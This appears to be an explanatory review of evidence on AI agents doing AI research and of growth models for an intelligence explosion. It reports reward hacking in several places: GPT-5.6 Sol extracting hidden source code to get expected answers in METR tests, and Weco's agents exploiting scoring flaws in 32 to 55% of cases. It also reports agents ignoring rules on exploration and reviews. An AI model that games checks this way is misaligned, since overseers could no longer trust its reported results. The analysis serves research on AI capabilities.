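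The companies' own reports also show strong engineering. Anthropic asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small language model, and reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. That doesn't mean Claude can make Anthropic's own training 52 times as fast, because the test code starts out unoptimised, while a company that spends so much on training has presumably already removed most of the waste from its own code. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues observe that OpenAI didn't mention this in the 81-page document it published about the model.

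METR compares models by their estimated "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

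| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable judgement about full automation, but it doesn't establish how much of the work the model could do.

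In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Running experiments

Agents are good at setting up and running experiments, which is mostly engineering. But the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly at deciding how large an experiment should be, how long to spend on it and when to stop, all of which require planning.

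Both agents finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent, although they could check it at any time and their instructions encouraged them to spend the rest. They tested ideas on small datasets, often ones they had made up or picked by hand, and treated a failure on such a test as a real finding, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who marked the paper, called this a "proof by example".

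Agents do much better when the experiments have a reliable score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one research agent to improve the code of another. A research agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the code that controls what the model tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work. The experiment changed only the harness.

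1. An editing agent reads earlier versions of the research agent, together with their scores, and proposes a rewrite of the best version.
2. The rewritten agent works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget.
3. The system scores its solutions on data that the agent never saw.
4. If the average score beats the previous best, the rewritten agent becomes the version that the editing agent works on next.

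In eight days without human help, the editing agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven of them. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The starting agent had been deliberately simplified, and about three fifths of the gain was needed to match the engineers' agent. In two other full runs, the system kept only two and four rewrites.

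The improvements carried over to other tasks. The final version also matched or beat the human-made agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the original set. Because the budget was fixed, the gains didn't come from using more computing power. This is good evidence that AI can do useful research on the software around a language model.

The paper by Srikanth and colleagues is weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement than its title suggests. The same human-made agent did the editing throughout, so the agent that improved was not the one making the improvements. The researchers also tried giving the editing job to one of the improved agents. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was a better editor than the human-made agent, which is what matters most for a feedback loop. The language models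 also stayed fixed, and training a better one is a much larger job than rewriting a harness. All the researchers work for Weco AI, which makes these agents, so the results need independent confirmation.

### Choosing what to work on

Almost no published tests cover choosing a research question. In the shadow evaluations, the agents received questions that people had already decided were worth months of work. In the experiment with the self-written harness, Weco's researchers chose both the tasks and the score.

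The shadow evaluations provide some evidence on the smaller choices within a project. The agents' first ideas were good, and the original researchers noticed that they resembled their own initial approaches, but the agents stopped exploring too soon. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The other agent settled on its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

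The agents tried their boldest ideas first and rejected ideas on weak evidence, so they were left with the dullest ones. A human researcher with the same list might have got much further by testing each idea properly. Research taste seems to involve both having good ideas and knowing how much failure to tolerate before abandoning one, and the agents were much better at the first.

AI companies know more about how good their systems are at AI research than they publish. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing staff. It found that human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), even though it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders,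 said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so readers have an independent organisation's judgement but not most of the reasons for it.

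Two other figures from inside Anthropic are good evidence that AI has become very useful there, but poor evidence that it has research taste. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and they describe people working with AI, not AI working alone. Anthropic also reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and leading work doesn't necessarily include deciding that it was worth doing.

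### Judging results

The agents in the shadow evaluations could find faults in their own work by using a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Many of its objections matched those of the human experts. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six measures the agent had designed couldn't prove that no measure would work, which was essentially Nguyen's complaint.

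Yet the papers hardly improved. The agents responded to basic objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to use different data or a different method. The AI reviews listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They also relied too much on the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had rated some of the early drafts favorably.

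Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI can judge research better than it can produce it, a developer could use its judgements as training feedback, and its ability to produce research might catch up. This would ease the evaluation problem. But they admit they don't know whether the reviewer was any good, because one that rejected everything would also have been right both times. A useful test would include strong papers as well as weak ones.

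Honest reporting of results is a separate problem. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In the Weco experiment, the original agent exploited flaws in the scoring in 55% of cases on a group of programming tasks outside the original set. The final version did so in 32% of cases, compared with 39% for the human-made agent. The improvement is welcome, particularly because nobody had selected for it, but a laboratory would still have to check every result from an agent that cheated at that rate.

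The shadow evaluations found no significant cheating of this kind. If anything, the agents abandoned attractive claims too readily when the data went against them. One reason may be that there was no automatic score to exploit, and experts would read the paper. Two projects are too few to show that agents are more honest in open-ended research, but the contrast suggests that cheating rates on scored tasks may not carry over to other research.

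### An uneven profile

Current systems are far better at some parts of AI research than at others, and the strength of the evidence also varies. The verdicts in this table are rough.

| Part of the work | What current agents can do | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Nearly everything a project needs, with little help | Strong, since independent tests and company reports agree |
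| Running experiments | Run hundreds, but plan them badly unless there is a clear score | Fairly strong for running them, limited for planning |
| Choosing problems | Suggest sensible approaches to a given question, then drop them too soon | Very weak for choosing the question itself |
| Judging results | Find many faults, but fail to act on the important ones | Limited, mainly two rejected papers |

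How much the weak rows matter depends on what kind of work AI laboratories mostly do. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development relies on open-ended research rather than on raising a well-specified score. Agents may already have a large part of the skill that laboratories need if most progress comes from many small, measurable improvements, but they have much less of it if progress depends on decisions like the one to train GPT-3. The results may also be out of date, since Anthropic finished training three stronger internal models between July and October 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the same tests on newer public models.

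The systems are already better at AI research than the median adult, who couldn't have run any of those experiments. They gained this skill, at least in engineering, before they could match ordinary people at everything else. The argument that AGI might be unable to improve AI because most humans can't do AI research assumes that AI would match ordinary people first and become good at research later.

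But several of the failures in the shadow evaluations involved abilities that ordinary adults have. The instructions set a limit of nine pages, but both papers ran onto a tenth, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review. The agents ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews, and they rushed as if they had one day instead of six. An agent that could repair four crashing machines in a data centre had trouble with things a sensible office worker does every week, such as pacing a project and changing the plan when everyone says it isn't working.

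This complicates the view that an AI could become good at research without broad abilities. An AI researcher doesn't need to cook or recognise faces, but it does need some everyday competence, which seems to be harder to train than programming. A laboratory could make up for this for now by having a person keep track of time and decide when to start again. To do AI research without human help, an AI would need somewhat broader abilities than today's agents have, though it could still be far from matching people at most tasks.

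## Whether AI that is good at AI research would cause a singularity

If an AI could do every part of AI research as well as the best people, including the planning that today's agents do badly, a laboratory could hand its research over to AI. Each improvement to the AI would then give the laboratory better researchers. Machine tools also helped to make better machine tools, but this never led to runaway improvement. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

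### A model with two exponents

Let A be the quality of AI software, for instance how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. A common model in the economics of innovation makes the growth rate of A proportional to

R^a × A^(−b).

The exponent a measures the returns to research effort. If a = 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast. If a is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b = 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

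While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a − b), so growth speeds up only if a exceeds b.

The table takes a = 1 and assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes one year.

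| | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | Equally long | 1.19 times as long |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 7.2 years | 20 years | 164 years |
| Time for infinitely many | 7.7 years | No finite time | No finite time |

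At b = 0.8, the model has a mathematical singularity after 7.7 years. At b = 1.25, growth keeps slowing but never stops, and software still becomes about a thousand times better in 25 years.

Growth that slows down can also be very fast at first. The table assumes that AI begins with the same research effort as people were providing. If automation multiplied that effort by 100 overnight and the model still held, every time in the table would be 100 times shorter. Even at b = 1.25, where each doubling takes longer than the last, software would improve a thousandfold in about three months.

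The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that AI can do all the research, that experiments need no extra compute or time, that training data never runs short, and that a and b stay the same however good the software becomes. It also treats one excellent researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones.

### The case for acceleration

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence favours acceleration. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

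They use the same model and take their values from an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated the ratio a/b in three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and growth speeds up whenever the ratio is above 1. Averaged over the subfields, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

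The same numbers imply infinite software quality after about 19 months, only two months later. The tenfold figure therefore comes from a part of the curve where the model is close to breaking down, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge it must do in the limit. Less extrapolation is needed for the more modest result that, on these values, progress would be twice as fast as today after nine or ten months.

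The estimates are uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for a/b includes values well below 1, and in one it runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting paper authors. Their data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If so, the true ratio with a fixed stock of chips would be lower. But most such estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which could make the estimated ratio too low.

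If AI could do expert-level AI research, the research effort could start out far larger than today's. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce) a day. AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the chips could supply about 20 million researcher-days a day. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models, and it leaves no capacity for customers. But even if OpenAI used only 1% of the chips for this work, the workforce would be much larger than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

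### Chips, money and other laboratories

Software research might not accelerate on its own but could still be part of a larger process that does. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would run more software. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

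In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research, so its result isn't a forecast of when a singularity will happen.

Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration, about 65% for the loop that improves chip technology, and about 80% for the one that produces more chips. It supported these figures with qualitative arguments, so they are best read as informed guesses. If they are right, the most likely acceleration would be the least sudden, because a developer can use better software almost immediately but may need years to build a chip factory.

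Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that laboratories can amplify one another's progress enough for it to accelerate, even if no single laboratory could do this alone. For example, an improvement worth 10 units at one laboratory might lead to another 7 units there in the next development cycle, after allowing for harder problems. If the laboratory were isolated, its gains would shrink with each cycle. But if the same improvement also leads to 4 units at a rival, and the rival's improvements have the same effects, every 10 units produce 11 in the next cycle, and the total gains grow. Progress could therefore be accelerating across the industry even if measurements inside one company don't show it.

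### Diminishing returns

The oldest objection is that good ideas run out. In Walsh's extreme example, each gain is half the previous one, so total progress can never pass a fixed limit. In the growth model, progress has no limit even when b = 1.25. It has one only if research becomes harder at an increasing rate. Burtsev's model meets this condition by assuming that each research paradigm has a limit and that difficulty rises without bound near it. Self-amplification then always ends, unless somebody finds a new paradigm.

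Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. It requires a/b to stay above 1 through one doubling after another, including doublings far beyond anything researchers have observed. The record in semiconductors, where Moore's law has needed ever more researchers, is evidence against this assumption, as is the record in agriculture.

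This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion. Even if a/b eventually fell below 1, that could happen after ten doublings, which would be a thousandfold improvement. The model could also fit AI software even if it doesn't fit semiconductors, although the semiconductor record should make us less confident that AI is an exception.

Acceleration could end early because AI improves only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Some processes also have low ceilings. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical efficiency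 can only become twice as efficient.

Nathan Lambert, who doubts that coding agents will easily become good researchers, expects many such losses. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that recursive self-improvement requires three things:

1. Models can keep improving themselves and producing new models.
2. Each model brings larger improvements than the one before.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

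Lambert thinks none of these assumptions will hold, because of friction. He expects AI models to become central to AI development. But he also expects that adding compute and agents will produce more repetition and waste, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

His third condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose that, because of friction, each doubling of software quality raises research effort by only 68% instead of 100%. In the growth model, this is equivalent to reducing *a* by a quarter. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, *a* would fall from 1.40 to 1.05, still slightly above *b*. So the loop can accelerate despite some friction, but on these numbers a little more would stop it from accelerating.

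Whether progress looks like a straight line also depends on how it is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, rises by about seven points each time training efficiency triples, if efficiency affects the index in the same way as compute. The index could therefore rise in a straight line while efficiency grew exponentially. Lambert's prediction would be compatible with exponential growth in efficiency, but not with a growth rate that keeps rising.

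### Experiments, compute and time

An artificial researcher would still need compute to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Millions more artificial researchers would have to share the same chips.

How serious this is depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If they can, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and the laboratory can run more of them. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, this advantage disappears. A laboratory that made training ten times as efficient would use the gain to build a more capable model, and would then need larger experiments to study it. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion would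 be impossible in this case. They consider the evidence on which case applies mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but some methods show their benefits only at large scale.

Compute may also limit how much good algorithms are worth. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula for capability,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further achieves nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Real algorithms aren't this dependent on scale. But the transformer did bring large gains at high compute and much smaller ones at low compute, so past progress is an uncertain guide to what AI could do on a fixed stock of chips.

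Training takes time as well as chips, and a large run can last three months or more. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits the speed of amplification no matter how much research effort a laboratory has. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next cycle, and a cycle takes six months, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also examines the effect of the time between rounds of research. Laboratories could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how far this can go.

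The economist Phil Trammell adds that some work has to happen in sequence (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He imagines trying to double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, make and test several improvements one after another. The usual growth models allow it, though, if there are enough engineers.

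Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", which includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as better software for coordinating agents. Research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. There are three possible outcomes:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual model still holds.
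- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This most weakens the scenario in which research effort jumps a hundredfold overnight, because the means of coordinating so many researchers may not exist yet. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he complains that nobody has properly measured one of the quantities that determine when it will happen.

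### More researchers or better ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI software can improve. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Greater efficiency is like adding more artificial researchers, while greater capability lets them take on work that previously needed people.

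The usual model combines the two, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models at OpenAI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this is implausible, for much the same reason that a million copies of a weak researcher might never have a great idea.

The point can also favour acceleration. If one genius can achieve more than any number of mediocre researchers, an improvement in quality adds more research effort than the model assumes. Chan and colleagues list this as a reason a/b could be higher than the estimates.

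The distinction also explains why tasks that AI can't do needn't prevent an explosion. If people still have to do 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can be at most ten times as fast. If AI learns to do half of the remaining work each year, the limit doubles each year, to 20 times and then 40. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. It might not, because the tasks left until last are likely to be the hardest to automate.

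### An explosion in some abilities only

AI that speeds up AI research might not improve as quickly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could become vastly better at programming, mathematics and making training more efficient, while its ability to treat patients or run a company improved at an ordinary pace.

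One reason to expect this is that code gives faster feedback than most other work. Chan and colleagues accept that training on automatically checked results has worked well in mathematics and coding, and that other fields, such as biology, may depend more on real-world evidence that is slow or expensive to collect.

A narrow acceleration might lead to a singularity, though it wouldn't be one itself because it wouldn't produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. The system could invent a learning method that works well in medicine without being good at medicine itself.

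### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the strength of the existing loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

1. **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
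2. **The response of research effort to capability**, which is how much an extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort.
3. **The response of capability to efficiency**, which is about 6.5 if efficiency has the same effect on the index as compute.

The second quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point has to make research roughly 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

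Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8, Anthropic staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9% figure (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain.

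The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of development. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to roughly 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. An error in the other direction is just as possible. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

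The average since early 2025 may also hide a recent increase. Anthropic's staff gave the fourfold figure in the spring of 2026, and by the autumn those using its best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Taken at face value, this further tripling would pass the 15% threshold if the models gained fewer than about eight points between the two surveys. But the surveys may not be comparable, and research as a whole speeds up less than people's own tasks do, because much of it is waiting for experiments.

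Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, gave a more cautious view in a July note about it published by METR (2026). They call the estimate "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop hasn't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

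METR's autumn assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This could be the result of a strengthening feedback loop, in which AI helps to improve AI, or of the company buying many more chips and hiring many more people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3 times a year, and the staff of leading laboratories grew two to three times a year until recently. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory can progress quickly without amplifying its own improvements, and it can start amplifying them before anyone notices an acceleration. To distinguish the effect of a feedback loop from that of more chips and staff, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and the companies publish little of this.

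### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of an explosion use different measures. A small METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, asked about growth in effective compute. Experts gave a median 20% chance that it would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so growing three times as fast would mean about a thousandfold a year. A forecaster could think this unlikely and still expect AI to speed up research considerably. The study also came before most of the recent growth in AI agents' research work.

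In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. This is far more confident than the METR forecasts, but it is mainly a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and progress might or might not keep accelerating after that.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how large an explosion would be once AI can fully automate AI research. They think this depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to further research and how close software already is to its limits. They give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year.

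Three years of progress separate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, from the leading models of early 2026. That much progress in twelve months would be extraordinary and would leave governments and companies very little time to adjust. Whether it would also take AI from human level to superintelligence depends on how far apart the two are. The growth model can't determine that distance because it measures the quality of software, not what the software can do.
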